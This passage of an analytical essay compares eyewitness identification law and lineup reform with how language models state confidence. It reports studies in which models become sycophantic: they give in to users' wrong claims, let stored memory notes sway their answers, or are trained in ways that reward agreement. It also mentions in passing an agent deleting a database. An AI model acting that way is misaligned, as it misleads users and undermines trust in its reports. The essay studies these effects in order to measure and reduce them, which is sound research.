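The longer lists reduce the circularity but don't remove it. A judge in New Jersey considers feedback a reason to doubt what the witness says about how certain she is and how well she saw, whereas under *Manson* he might weigh her inflated account against the suggestion. But he still has to estimate how good her view was, often from what she says. An officer's record of an early, hesitant statement would therefore be as useful at the hearing as at the trial.

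### Lawson in Oregon and Perry in the Supreme Court

The Oregon Supreme Court had used a test similar to the one in *Manson* since *State v. Classen* in 1979. The test's limits became clear in *State v. Lawson*. A woman who had survived a shooting could not identify Samuel Lawson soon afterwards, but police later took her to watch him at a court hearing. By the trial, she was certain he was the gunman. In 2010, the state's Court of Appeals agreed that police had used unduly suggestive procedures but still found her identification reliable enough for the jury.

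In 2012 the Oregon Supreme Court abandoned the *Classen* test and ordered a new trial for Lawson. It relied on the state's ordinary rules of evidence instead of constitutional due process. Under those rules, witnesses may testify only about what they have perceived, so the prosecution has to show that the identification is probably based on what the witness saw during the crime. Even then, the judge can exclude the identification if the risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as evidence.

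The US Supreme Court moved in the other direction the same year. In *Perry v. New Hampshire*, a woman had seen a man trying to break into cars outside her building. When an officer asked her to describe him, she pointed through her window at Barion Perry, who was standing in the car park beside another officer. The scene was suggestive, but the police had not arranged it. According to Discover, the question was whether eyewitness testimony requires a pretrial hearing or special instructions even when police have done nothing wrong. The Court ruled 8 to 1 against Perry, holding that due process requires a judge to examine reliability only when the police have arranged the suggestive circumstances. Otherwise, defendants must rely on other safeguards, such as cross-examination.

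| | Federal rule (*Manson* and *Perry*) | New Jersey (*Henderson*) | Oregon (*Lawson*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What leads to close scrutiny | Unnecessary suggestion arranged by police | Some evidence of suggestion | Signs that the identification may not come from the crime |
| Who must persuade the judge | The defendant | The defendant, after the prosecution offers evidence of reliability | The prosecution, that the witness is relying on her own perception |
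| Main test | Five factors weighed against suggestion | System and estimator variables | Ordinary rules of evidence |

The difference matters most for influences that don't come from the police. If a witness became certain after seeing the defendant on television, or after sharing a taxi with another witness, *Perry* would not entitle the defendant to a hearing on reliability. Yet that rise in confidence is no more informative than one that follows an officer's praise. The *Perry* majority's reasoning makes more sense if exclusion is mainly meant to deter police misconduct, because excluding the evidence can't deter people outside the police. But *Manson* also emphasised keeping unreliable evidence from juries, and for that purpose it is hard to see why the source of the suggestion should matter.

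### The dispute over New Jersey's instruction

In 2012, New Jersey adopted a jury instruction stating that some research had linked high confidence with accuracy, but that confidence is generally an unreliable indicator of accuracy. Wixted and Wells objected in 2017 that the instruction ignores the difference between a witness's first statement and later ones. A juror who follows it would give a hesitant first identification the same weight as a confident one.

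A jury that discounts all statements of confidence can hurt innocent defendants as well as help guilty ones. If a witness said "I think so" at the lineup and "I'm positive" at the trial, the first statement may be the best evidence the defence has, and the jury may disregard it along with the second.

New Jersey's court did consider the timing of confidence. *Henderson* required officers to record how sure a witness is at the time of the identification, in her own words and before any feedback. Wixted and Wells's complaint is therefore stronger against the general sentence in the instruction than against the ruling as a whole.

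Berkowitz and colleagues' warning about influences before the first lineup supports another reply. A judge writing an instruction for every trial can't assume that the lineup was fair or that the witness had not already seen the suspect's picture. Telling jurors that early confidence is reliable would mislead them if either assumption was false. The best instruction may be a conditional one that tells jurors to ask when and under what conditions the witness first expressed confidence, to take a hesitant first statement seriously, and to give little weight to certainty in court.

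In 2015, Papailiou, Yokum and Robertson tested the New Jersey instruction on 335 mock jurors, who watched a 35-minute murder trial with either a strong or a weak identification. Each juror heard either the New Jersey instruction or a standard one. The odds of a guilty vote were about two and a half times as high with the standard instruction, so the wording of an instruction can change verdicts.

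The New Jersey instruction reduced guilty votes about equally for strong and weak identifications. It lowered jurors' overall belief in the witness without improving their discrimination between reliable and unreliable identifications. Whether that is a benefit depends on how much jurors believed witnesses to begin with. If they convict too readily on any identification, greater scepticism will prevent some wrongful convictions, but it will also free some guilty defendants whom a reliable witness identified. The experiment measured individual votes after a short video, whereas a real jury deliberates for longer and hears more evidence.

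### Identifications made for the first time in court

Some states have also restricted identifications in the courtroom, where a witness can see which person is the defendant. Courts in Massachusetts in 2014 and New Jersey in 2023 ruled that a witness who has not identified the defendant before may do so at trial only if there is good reason. Since 2016, Connecticut has required prosecutors to get a judge's permission before such an identification. These rules apply at trial, when confidence is least informative, but they are narrower than the proposal by Wixted, Wells and colleagues, because a witness who picked the suspect from a lineup can usually still identify him in court.

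In June 2026, the US Supreme Court refused to hear Charles Flores's case. The refusal sets no precedent, so it does not settle whether a jury should give more weight to a witness's first test than to her certainty in court.

### What reformers ask of the police

Courts can't later restore a confidence statement that nobody recorded, so psychologists have also tried to change how officers run lineups. The 1998 recommendations by Wells and colleagues came from a subcommittee that the American Psychology/Law Society had appointed two years earlier. The subcommittee compared a lineup to an experiment in which the police test the hypothesis that their suspect is the culprit. An experimenter who knows which answer supports her hypothesis may give it away without meaning to, and so may an officer who knows which person is the suspect.

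In 2014 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences recommended blind administration, standard instructions, an immediate record of the witness's confidence and video of the whole procedure. It also asked courts to hold pretrial inquiries where appropriate and to let juries hear about earlier identifications. In 2020 Wells and five colleagues, including Wixted, expanded the 1998 recommendations from four to nine. The additions included video recording, a rule against repeating an identification procedure with the same suspect, and a requirement that police have evidence against a suspect before putting him in a lineup.

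The measures depend on one another. An officer who doesn't know which person is the suspect can't tell a witness that she chose the suspect, but she may learn it later, so the officer still has to record her confidence immediately. The rule against repeated tests keeps a later, more confident identification from replacing the first.

Blind administration can be difficult for a small police department where every officer knows who the suspect is. One solution is to put each photograph in a separate folder and shuffle the folders, so that the officer can't tell which face the witness is looking at. This keeps the officer from steering the choice, but he must also say nothing about the result until he has written down the witness's confidence.

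Adoption began slowly. Within a year of *Henderson*, the ABA Journal's *Show Me Your ID* reported that Texas had become the tenth state to require police departments to have written lineup procedures designed to reduce mistakes. Some of the country's largest departments were already using blind administration. Wells, who had studied lineups for 35 years, told the magazine that recent progress "seems like a runaway train" compared with the first 30 years. In January 2017, the US Department of Justice instructed its own agencies to use blind procedures for photo arrays and to record witnesses' confidence.

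The best evidence of how often witnesses get a good lineup would come from a sample of case files showing whether officers ran each lineup blind, recorded confidence before giving feedback and kept a video. A count of state laws can't measure this, because officers may not follow a written policy that the law requires, and a department may have a policy without being required to. The federal rule gives officers little reason to use these lineup safeguards, because under *Manson* a judge may still admit an identification from a poor procedure, and the witness's certainty at trial can help to justify admitting it.

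## System and estimator variables, for witnesses and for AI

New Jersey's two lists come from a distinction that Gary Wells drew more than 30 years before *Henderson*. In *Applied Eyewitness*, Wells (1978) sorted the influences on a witness's accuracy by whether the justice system can control them. Police choose the fillers and instructions in a lineup, so research on these system variables can prevent mistakes. Research on estimator variables, such as the lighting at the crime, can only help a court decide how far to believe the witness, because the justice system can't change them. Wells concluded that research on system variables would usually be more useful.

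This was a judgment about usefulness, not about which variables have larger effects. *Estimator and System Variables in Eyewitness Identification*, an encyclopedia entry, points out that the two kinds also interact. System variables have the most effect when memory is weak. For example, failing to warn a witness that the culprit may be absent usually leads to more mistakes, but it would hardly matter if the witness were looking for her own mother.

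System variables can also help a court estimate accuracy. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025) separates prospective methods, which try to get more accurate testimony, from retrospective ones, which assess testimony that already exists. Courts need retrospective methods because by the time of the trial, a judge can't change how the lineup was run, just as he can't change the lighting at the crime scene. But a judge who knows that the suspect was the only man in the lineup with a moustache has a reason to doubt the identification.

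Researchers later divided both system and estimator variables into two types. General-impairment variables make a witness less accurate without favouring any particular face, while suspect-bias variables push her towards the suspect. A missing warning and a poor view of the crime are both general impairments. A suspect who stands out in the lineup creates a bias, and so does a witness's memory of a customer whom she mistakes for the robber, although the police can't control her memory.

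Fillers protect an innocent suspect much better against impairment than against bias. If 60 witnesses guess at random among six faces, about 50 will choose a filler and reveal their mistake. If the suspect stands out and 40 of the 60 choose him, only 20 mistakes will be visible.

### Where confidence belongs

Confidence doesn't fit easily into either of Wells's original classes. Researchers traditionally called it an estimator variable because they wanted to use it to estimate accuracy and thought the justice system couldn't control it. Experiments on feedback then showed that police can change both a witness's confidence and how well it predicts accuracy. The encyclopedia entry therefore says that confidence has taken on some properties of a system variable.

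A more basic difficulty is that lighting and lineup instructions affect whether a witness identifies the right person, whereas her confidence is a response to the lineup. It may indicate whether she was right, but it didn't make her right or wrong. Wells came close to this point in 1978, when he suggested that conditions at the crime might affect some measurable response, so witnesses' reports about themselves might help show who was accurate.

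In 2020 he classed such responses separately, as reflector variables. Arnould's *reflector variable* quotes his definition of them as behaviours during the identification procedure that vary with whether the suspect is innocent or guilty. They include the witness's confidence, how long she takes to decide and what she says while deciding. The definition covers only behaviour during the procedure, so it excludes a witness's certainty in court a year later.

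Several reflectors together may predict accuracy better than one. In *Beyond the confidence-accuracy relation*, Ayala, Smith and Wells tested confidence together with decision time and the language witnesses use to justify their decisions. In *Eyewitness Decision Processes*, Mansour, Beaudry and colleagues (2024) report that witnesses' accounts of how they decided can predict accuracy, but that evidence that these accounts improve a prediction already using confidence and response time is limited and mixed.

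If confidence reflected every effect of a bad view, a court that knew a witness's initial confidence could ignore the view. *The Role of Estimator Variables in Eyewitness Identification*, the 2018 study by Semmler and colleagues, supports something close to this, since even witnesses who saw the culprit from far away could be accurate when they were confident. Giacona and colleagues tested the idea with the Houston police lineups in *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field*, counting how many of seven estimator variables were unfavourable in each case. When no more than one was unfavourable, 87% of the high-confidence identifications were of the suspect rather than a filler, compared with 71% when two or more were.

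That fall of 16 points exaggerates the danger to innocent suspects, because it counts filler choices as errors. If the lineups were fair, witnesses should again have chosen about one innocent suspect for every five fillers. Out of 100 confident identifications made after a good view, 13 were of fillers, so about three of the 87 suspects identified would be innocent. After a poor view, 29 were of fillers, so about six of the 71 suspects would be innocent. Accuracy would then be about 97% after a good view and 92% after a poor one. Confidence therefore seems to reflect much of the effect of a poor view, but the error rate for confident identifications of suspects still more than doubles.

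### Applying the distinction to a language model

Applying Wells's distinction to language models is a proposal, not an established classification. The candidate system variables are how the confidence question is worded, whether the model can see its earlier answer, whether the questioner reveals a preferred answer, how often the question is repeated, and what the software logs. The candidate estimator variables are how difficult the question is and how well the training data covered the subject. Stated confidence, token probability and agreement among repeated samples are reflector variables.

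Unlike the other system variables, logging changes neither the answer nor the confidence, only whether anyone can later compare the first report with a revised one. The same is true of police records. *European exonerations* lists failure to record a witness's confidence among the practices that increase the risk of false identification, but a record can't alter a choice the witness has already made. The article also cites Mickes and Wixted's argument that wrongful convictions may come less from weak memory than from the system's failure to preserve and prioritise the witness's first response.

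Difficulty is an estimator variable that matters to users of AI even when the model has stated its confidence. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra's high ratings for open conjectures were far less reliable than GPT-5.2's for gaps in proofs. The models and tasks both differ, but the comparison shows that a high rating means little unless one knows the kind of question. A company can't make a particular question easier, but it can choose which kinds of question its chatbot will accept, much as police can require evidence before putting a suspect in a lineup.

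The two kinds of variable also interact similarly in witnesses and AI. Pushback had less effect on Huang and Zhang's models when the models' earlier verdicts had been unanimous, much as a missing warning has less effect on a witness with a strong memory.

The difference between bias and impairment matters when choosing a check, because repeated sampling is better at exposing impairment. Suppose a user's message names a wrong answer and the model adopts it. Asking the same question ten times with the message still in the context may produce the same mistake ten times, so agreement among the samples is falsely reassuring. If a confusing question makes the model guess instead, the samples will probably differ. Fillers are also better at exposing impairment than bias, for much the same reason.

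### How the question changes stated confidence

The best way to test the effect of wording is to keep the answer the same and change only the question about confidence. In their study of guessing games, Zhang and colleagues recorded each model's guess once and then measured its confidence in that guess in several ways. The table gives the average confidence of two large models, on a scale from 0 to 100, before the researchers added another clue.

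| Request | Llama 3.1 70B, cities | Llama 3.1 70B, objects | Qwen 2.5 72B, cities | Qwen 2.5 72B, objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State your confidence | 71 | 87 | 76 | 78 |
| Think step by step, then state it | 78 | 85 | 81 | 82 |
| Is the answer true? | 88 | 95 | 52 | 81 |
| Do the clues rule out every other answer? | 14 | 20 | 65 | 80 |

The upper two rows are numbers that the models output as text. The lower two, P(True) and P(Sufficient), are calculated from the models' token probabilities. Each pair therefore compares two prompts using the same type of measure.

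The largest difference is in Llama 3.1 70B. Its confidence in the same guesses about cities was 88 when the question was whether the guess was true, but 14 when the question was whether the clues were sufficient. The answers don't conflict, since the questions differ, but someone who saw only one of the numbers, labelled "confidence", would badly misjudge the other.

Since the models guessed correctly only 16–34% of the time over the whole of these games, the lower number was often closer to their accuracy. For Llama 3.1 70B, the average gap between confidence and accuracy at each stage of the city game was 80 points with P(True) and 5 with P(Sufficient). For Qwen 2.5 72B, however, the gap in the object game was slightly larger with P(Sufficient), at 46 points rather than 42.

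Asking these two models to think first had smaller effects, but it could still make overconfidence worse. In Qwen 2.5 7B, it raised average stated confidence in guesses about cities from 69 to 81, although the model was right only 13% of the time over the whole game. Some of the paper's calibration figures for this prompt look wrong. One gives an average gap of 96 points for a model that was right 48% of the time and usually became more confident as it received more clues. A gap that large would require the model to be almost certain when wrong and have almost no confidence when right.

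The layout of the information also affects a model's stated confidence. When the researchers replaced the conversation about a city with a summary, Llama 3.1 70B's stated confidence rose from 81 to 88 without a matching gain in accuracy. The same change lowered the smaller Llama model's stated confidence from 87 to 73. A company therefore can't correct for a change in layout by subtracting the same number of points from every model's rating.

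Even a reminder that the model might be wrong can count as part of the wording, since Qwen 2.5 7B's stated confidence fell after such a reminder in Tran's experiment. These results justify treating the question's wording as a system variable, but they don't identify one wording that works best for every model.

### Training and retrieved documents

Training is the hardest variable to classify because users and developers differ in how much they control it. A user can't control how a model was trained, just as a detective can't control the lighting at a crime, so for the user training is an estimator variable. It is a system variable for the developer, who chose much of the data and decided which replies to reward.

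| Factor | User | Company building a product on the model | Developer of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the confidence question | Controls it | Controls it | Controls it |
| Visibility of earlier answers | Can start a new chat | Controls it | Controls it in its own products |
| Documents the software retrieves | Can supply others | Controls the search | Controls the search in its own products |
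| Training data and rewards | No control | May be able to train the model further | Controls them |
| Whether a reliable source exists | No control | No control | No control |

Police, prosecutors and judges also control different things, but Wells could treat them as one justice system because they are all parts of the state and handle the same case. The people who build, adapt and use an AI model may never have contact with one another. A claim that something is a system variable for AI is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which of these people control it.

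Timing makes training even harder to classify. According to the encyclopedia entry, anything that happens before or during the crime is necessarily an estimator variable, and system variables arise only once an investigation begins. Training happens before anyone asks the model a question, so a rule based on timing would make it an estimator variable, while a rule based on control would make it a system variable for the developer. The two rules agree for witnesses because nobody in the justice system controls how a witness sees a crime.

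Control is the better guide, because Wells's reason for the distinction was that people can prevent only what they control. Before releasing a model, a developer can train it to ignore planted mistakes, as Nam and colleagues did. A user can't, but she might trust a model less if she knew that its training had rewarded agreement. The coverage of the training data also changes from a system variable to an estimator variable. A developer preparing a new model can add medical texts, but once the model is in use, their absence is a reason to doubt its medical answers.

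The quality of retrieved documents combines two variables. The existence of good evidence is an estimator variable for everyone involved, since no search tool can find a reliable source for the date of a treaty if there isn't one. Which passages the tool selects is a system variable for whoever runs it, and Tran's experiment with single sentences showed how much that selection can matter.

An irrelevant passage can impair a model, and one that names a wrong answer can bias it, but a passage can also be good evidence that should change the model's answer. Banning praise from officers excludes no evidence, because praise adds nothing to what a witness remembers of a face. Banning passages would exclude good evidence along with bad, so the company has to check whether the passages support the new answer. It can do this only if its software has kept them.

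### An elicitation procedure modelled on the lineup

In the Association for Psychological Science's *Injecting Science Into Police Lineups*, Wells says psychologists find it useful to compare a lineup to an experiment because they already know how experiments go wrong, and lineups can go wrong in all the same ways. A request for a model's confidence can also be run as an experiment. Suppose a curator wants to ask a museum's chatbot when the museum bought a painting. The lineup reforms suggest five steps.

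The software first asks the question in a fresh context. It includes any documents that the answer should depend on but leaves out the chatbot's earlier answers and the curator's opinion. There is evidence that earlier answers, whether real or planted, can distort a model's later confidence. A fresh context won't necessarily correct a mistake, though, as Tran's persistent errors showed. The software should also present the documents in the same layout every time.

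The rating has a problem that lineups don't, because a model usually has to see its answer to rate it, and seeing it may raise its confidence. A developer could instead sample answers repeatedly in separate contexts. Another option would be to present the answer as another model's, since this removed Gemma's bias towards its first answer. That experiment measured whether Gemma changed its answer, not how it rated it, so a developer would have to test this on ratings first.

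The chatbot answers "1927" and states 70% confidence. The software now records both, along with the exact wording of the request, the documents and the model version, before the curator can respond. Results from Zhang and colleagues, who built MTCal, support recording confidence this early. They measured three models' confidence in four ways on three sets of questions, without added calibration. Expected calibration error was higher after a persuasive message than before it in 33 of the 36 combinations, including eight of the nine that used stated confidence. But Tran found a case in which the error of stated confidence fell after persuasion. Neither result would justify preferring the first report after the user had supplied good evidence.

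Police reform suggests recording a model's confidence even when it declines to answer. According to Newswise, the original recommendations included a confidence statement only after a positive identification, but the 2020 version extends this to whatever the witness decides. The case for doing the same with models rests mainly on the analogy with witnesses. But in Tran's abstention test, the model withheld many answers it had previously got right as well as errors, so a refusal alone doesn't separate the two. A confidence rating might help, if ratings tend to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones.

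The questioner should stay neutral. If the curator types "It was 1931, wasn't it?", the model's reply will partly reflect her belief. Evidence from models strongly supports keeping a preferred answer out of the question, and gives some support for leaving out hints that the model may have made a mistake. The evidence against praise is weaker, so a ban on it would rest mostly on its effects on witnesses.

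The software can also approximate blind administration by sending a fixed request written before anyone knew what answer the curator expected. That would prevent accidental hints, but the evidence for hiding the expected answer from a human questioner comes from research on people. The model experiments varied the wording of the message, not what its writer knew.

To test how a challenge affects confidence, the software returns to the recorded first answer and starts several separate continuations. In one, it only repeats the question. In another, it reports the curator's belief that the date was 1931, and in a third, it supplies a page from the museum's purchase ledger. Each time, the software measures the model's confidence in 1927, even if the model now prefers another date. The figures below are invented.

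| Continuation | Confidence in 1927 | Change from the first report | Change compared with repeating the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the question | 74% | +4 | — |
| Gives the curator's opinion | 40% | −30 | −34 |
| Supplies a ledger page giving 1931 | 10% | −60 | −64 |

Without the repeated question, the museum would underestimate the effect of the curator's opinion by four points. Experiments on models directly support this comparison. Huang and Zhang needed a similar baseline, and the guessing games used empty exchanges for the same purpose. Because a model's replies can vary at random, the museum would need to run each continuation many times. It should also test the model on some questions with known answers and challenge it with both right and wrong suggestions. Otherwise the museum might choose a model that keeps its right answers only because it never changes its answers.

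Finally, the software shows the first report beside the later one and explains what happened between them. The curator might read that the chatbot gave 1927 at 70% before anyone commented, and 1931 at 90% after it received the ledger page. ConfChat used information from the first turn to make Llama's accuracy more stable under persuasion, which supports keeping that information. But ConfChat uses it to choose the model's words, so its success doesn't show that people make better decisions when they see two confidence reports.

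The case for showing both reports therefore depends on the analogy with eyewitnesses, and even the research on jurors is mixed. The museum could test the display by giving some staff both reports and others only the latest one, then counting how often each group accepted a wrong date. The test should include cases in which the chatbot was right to change its answer, because staff who always trusted the first report would reject a correction based on the ledger as well as a change based on the curator's unsupported opinion.

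## Where the comparison between witnesses and language models fails

The procedure for the museum's chatbot borrows a rule from eyewitness research that the first report deserves more weight than later ones. For a witness, the rule assumes that her first report is closest to the evidence, which is her memory of the culprit, and that what she hears or sees afterwards can change her report without adding to that evidence.

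Neither premise applies to a language model in quite the same way. Researchers can repeat a model's first test from the same starting point, and a user may give the model correct information that it lacked.

### Closeness to the evidence

A witness's first report is closest to the evidence because her memory changes with time and with every test. A lineup makes the faces in it more familiar. *Identification Performance During Quarantine by COVID-19 Pandemic* adds that recalling a memory may make it temporarily open to change, a process psychologists call reconsolidation, so that features of the fillers' faces become part of her memory of the culprit. In an article from the Association for Psychological Science, Wixted says that once a memory is contaminated, "there is no way to decontaminate it."

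A model's knowledge lies in its weights, the numbers set during training. These stay fixed during a conversation, so the model's tenth answer draws on the same weights as its first. Only the context differs, because it now includes the user's objections and the model's own replies. The first answer is worth recording because its context lacks those influences, not because it comes early. If the user asks again next month in an empty chat, and the company still runs the same model, the new answer will reflect the weights just as directly.

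A model's early answer can also be based on less evidence than a later one. If the curator pastes in the purchase ledger at the third turn, the model has given its first two answers without the best source.

### Repeating the first test

Developers use a model through a programming interface. Anthropic describes its own as stateless by default, meaning that it keeps nothing between requests, so the developer's software sends the whole conversation each time. Any messages the software leaves out can't affect the reply. Anthropic also offers a beta feature that stores a conversation's messages for a short time, but it does not change the model's weights.

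Because a model is stateless, researchers can collect independent samples of its answers. If a model answers "1927" in 70% of fresh contexts, an estimate of that rate from *n* runs has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / n), which is about 14 percentage points for ten runs and 5 for 100.

Witnesses can't provide samples like these. *Individual differences in eyewitness accuracy across multiple lineups of faces* reports experiments in which people viewed six lineups. Most people decided correctly on any given lineup but not consistently on all six, and the article suggests that consistency may indicate accuracy. This resembles repeated sampling of a model, except that a witness remembers the earlier lineups.

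Researchers can also make more exact comparisons with models than with witnesses. An experiment with witnesses can measure how much praise raises certainty on average, but not how sure a particular witness would have been without it. With a model, researchers can copy a conversation, add praise to only one copy, and run both many times.

Restoring the starting state exactly can be hard in practice. Tran tried to recompute a model's activations for its first answers without the rest of the conversation. The recomputed activations were too different from the recorded ones to use, with a cosine similarity of 0.81, below the planned minimum of 0.95.

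Repeated runs also can't correct what a model has learned wrongly, because they all use the same weights, even though no run influences another. If the training data gave the wrong date for the painting, most runs may repeat it, just as most of Tran's persistent errors returned in a fresh chat. A thousand runs measure the model's usual answer more precisely than a hundred do, but they don't make that answer more likely to be right.

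### Assistants that keep notes

Many people use models through products that keep information between chats. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* describes memories that users ask ChatGPT to save and, since April 2025, information that it gathers from past conversations. OpenAI calls this gathering "dreaming". It says that saved memories tend to become incorrect or irrelevant over time, and that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory that came from it. Users can avoid stored memories by switching the feature off or opening a Temporary Chat.

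Assistants usually add these notes as text to the system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's first message (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *PersistBench*). The model's weights stay the same, but a new chat now begins with notes about the user, which may include her mistaken opinions.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such information makes models more sycophantic. For two weeks, 38 people used a chatbot for their ordinary queries, averaging about 90 each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts. They had adapted these from Reddit posts whose readers had judged the writer at fault, so they counted a reply as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

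The table shows how often this happened without context, and by how many percentage points that rate changed when the model received either the user's past conversations or a short memory profile based on them.

| Model | No context | Past conversations | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
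| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

For three models, the short profile had a larger effect than the conversations it came from. But the profile was accompanied by an instruction to personalise the reply, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than the information about the user.

In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) identified the way memory software writes its notes as another cause. They simulated conversations in which a user expressed a misconception, stored them in one of three commercial memory systems, and later asked a model a related question. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 gave the answer that matched the misconception, counting only questions it had answered correctly without any earlier conversation.

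| Form of the earlier conversation | Science and medicine | Moral stories |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

Bensal and colleagues attribute much of the increase to reducing a conversation to a few short notes. On the moral stories, Mem0 kept an average of 47 tokens per conversation, and its notes could preserve the user's opinion but lose the assistant's correction. With Mem0, the model gave in on about 42% of the moral stories even when the assistant had criticised the user's view, but on 7% when the user had also admitted the mistake. Unlike a witness who forgets who told her a detail, the software had a full transcript and discarded the useful part.

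*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller effect. It counted agreement as a fault only when the user's claim called for correction or doubt. When 14 models were given a one-paragraph profile of an invented user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different user made little difference, so the effect came from what the profile contained. The increase fell to about 4 points when 32,000 tokens of unrelated science, maths and coding came between the profile and the question.

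PersistBench gives a far higher figure, a median failure rate of 97% across 18 models. However, Pulipaka and colleagues built the test by searching for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, so the rate applies to difficult cases rather than ordinary use.

All four studies measured agreement rather than confidence. They show that stored notes can bias a model's first answer in a new chat, but not that the notes make the model more confident in that answer.

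### Agents and later training

An agent on a long task may write the records it later reads. For example, an agent looking for a software fault might note that the database is probably the cause, then read the note in a new context and treat the guess as a finding. This seems likely, because planted mistakes in a task's history make a model's later work less accurate. But Pulipaka and colleagues did not test agents, and the other three studies of stored information tested only single replies. An agent can also change things outside its context, such as by deleting a database, and clearing the conversation does not undo those changes.

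Later training on user feedback changes the model's weights, so it is the closest counterpart to a change in a witness's memory. If users reward agreement, the next version of the model may be more likely to agree from the first message, even with people who never gave feedback.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for this incentive in three collections of human preferences and found it weak. In Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies, the winning reply was more agreeable than the losing one in 28% of comparisons, less agreeable in 20%, and tied in the rest. Across the three collections, the preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. But when Chatbot Arena users made invalid moral claims, the gap widened from about 9 points to 23. The researchers did not train models on these votes, so they did not measure the effect on a model's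 behaviour.

The researchers trained a small Llama model using another language model as the judge, which scored replies according to written instructions. When the instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness and social harmony, the trained model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of replies, compared with 36.9% when they favoured the opposite values. The difference is small, even though the researchers had chosen 20 values likely to reward agreement.

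Unlike a witness's original memory, the old version of a model can be kept after the model is changed. A developer who has saved a copy can run it and compare its answers with those of the new version.

### When later input is evidence

An officer who says "Good" tells a witness nothing about how well a face matches her memory. A user's feedback to a model can be more informative, because the questions are usually about the world and the user may know the answer. Tran's models corrected most of their persistent errors when the user supplied the right answer. In Bensal and colleagues' experiments, when the simulated user had been right, stored notes led models to correct 72–87% of their errors on moral stories and 38–43% on scientific questions.

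Witnesses and models are also used differently. A witness reports what she remembers, and the jury combines her report with the other evidence. People often want a model to combine the evidence itself. If the curator has supplied the ledger and wants the most likely date, the model should use everything in its context, so its latest answer may deserve the most weight.

But a user who wants an independent opinion is in the same position as the jury. Suppose the curator thinks there is a 60% chance that the museum bought the painting in 1931 rather than 1927, and the model has no evidence either way. She tells the model her opinion, and it replies that 1931 is 60% likely. If she treats this reply as independent evidence, she will multiply her odds of 1.5 by another 1.5 and become 69% sure, although she has learned nothing about the date. To get an independent opinion, she needs the answer the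 model gives before it reads hers.

### Rising and falling confidence

After an identification, witnesses mostly become more confident, while models often lose confidence in their first answer when a user challenges it. This may be partly because they get different feedback. Police have a reason to welcome it when a witness picks their suspect, while users have a reason to write back when they doubt an answer. But witnesses and models also respond differently to disagreement. Disagreement from an officer usually has little effect on a witness, while opposing advice changed Gemma's confidence far more than it should have.

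People also tend to favour information that supports a choice they have made, which psychologists call confirmation bias. Kumaran and colleagues found no such bias in the models they tested, but they could not rule it out when the first answer was visible. Gemma's confidence was then mostly above 0.9, so it had little room to rise.

How to correct for a change in confidence depends on its direction. If a witness has stated their confidence twice, relying on the lower statement is usually a sensible precaution. With a model, the same rule would let a user reduce the model's confidence in a right answer simply by objecting.

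### Rereading an earlier report

When nobody records a witness's confidence, she has to work out later how sure she was, and praise can distort her estimate. A model that wrote "70%" in its first turn can repeat that number exactly in its tenth, as long as the software has kept the full conversation in its context. It can't look up its earlier token probabilities, because they were never part of the text.

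The context may also not be an accurate record of the conversation. Anthropic tells developers that earlier replies need not have come from Claude, so software can insert an answer or a confidence rating that the model never gave, much as Nam and colleagues planted wrong answers.

A model may also fail to use a record that would correct the user. *OP-Bench* (2026) tests for "memory-level sycophancy", in which an assistant confirms a memory that is not in its stored records. For instance, the assistant might agree when a user wrongly claims to have told it about an allergy.

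Even a genuine record can affect a model's judgment. Gemma became more confident when shown its own first answer, without any new evidence. A company that wants to compare two confidence reports can keep the first one outside the model's context and show it only to the user.

### Memory and belief

People call a model's weights, context and stored notes "memory", but none of them works quite like a witness's memory of a face. A witness remembers an event she experienced, and recalling it can change the memory. Answering a question does not change a model's weights, which contain what it learned in training. The model's context is a transcript of the conversation, and its stored notes are more like a diary that someone else may have written.

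The case for describing witnesses and models in the same words is that they behave similarly. In one common sense, a belief is a state that helps explain what someone says, how sure she is and when she changes her mind. Kumaran and colleagues write about models' beliefs in roughly this sense, and Gemma's initial confidence predicted when it would change its answer. They also cite Fleming and Daw's theory that people use their own choices as evidence when judging whether they were right. Models that become surer after seeing their earlier answers may be doing something similar. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that people and models both sacrifice some accuracy to stay consistent.

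Tran's results are evidence against attributing one such belief to a model. The four measures of confidence often moved in different directions after the same message, so Tran argues that they can't all be estimates of one underlying confidence.

Disagreement between confidence measures shows that researchers can't treat them as interchangeable, but not that the model has no belief. A broken thermometer can disagree with a working one even though there is only one temperature. In Qwen 2.5 7B, P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well before and after a user argued for a wrong answer (AUROC 0.85 and 0.86), while the AUROC for token probability fell from 0.85 to 0.63. P(True) may therefore reflect a fairly stable judgment that token probability misses, though this evidence comes from one model and 195 questions. Measures can also disagree in people. What Fukushima's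 witnesses said about testifying sometimes didn't match what they agreed to do.

A company can record a model's first report without deciding whether the model has beliefs. It only needs to know how well the report predicts accuracy and how later messages change it, both of which it can measure. Remedies that depend on human memory are harder to apply to models. Private thought before feedback may have protected witnesses by giving them a judgment to remember. A model would have no such judgment to recall unless its software kept its earlier thoughts in the context, and rereading them might make the model more confident in a wrong answer.
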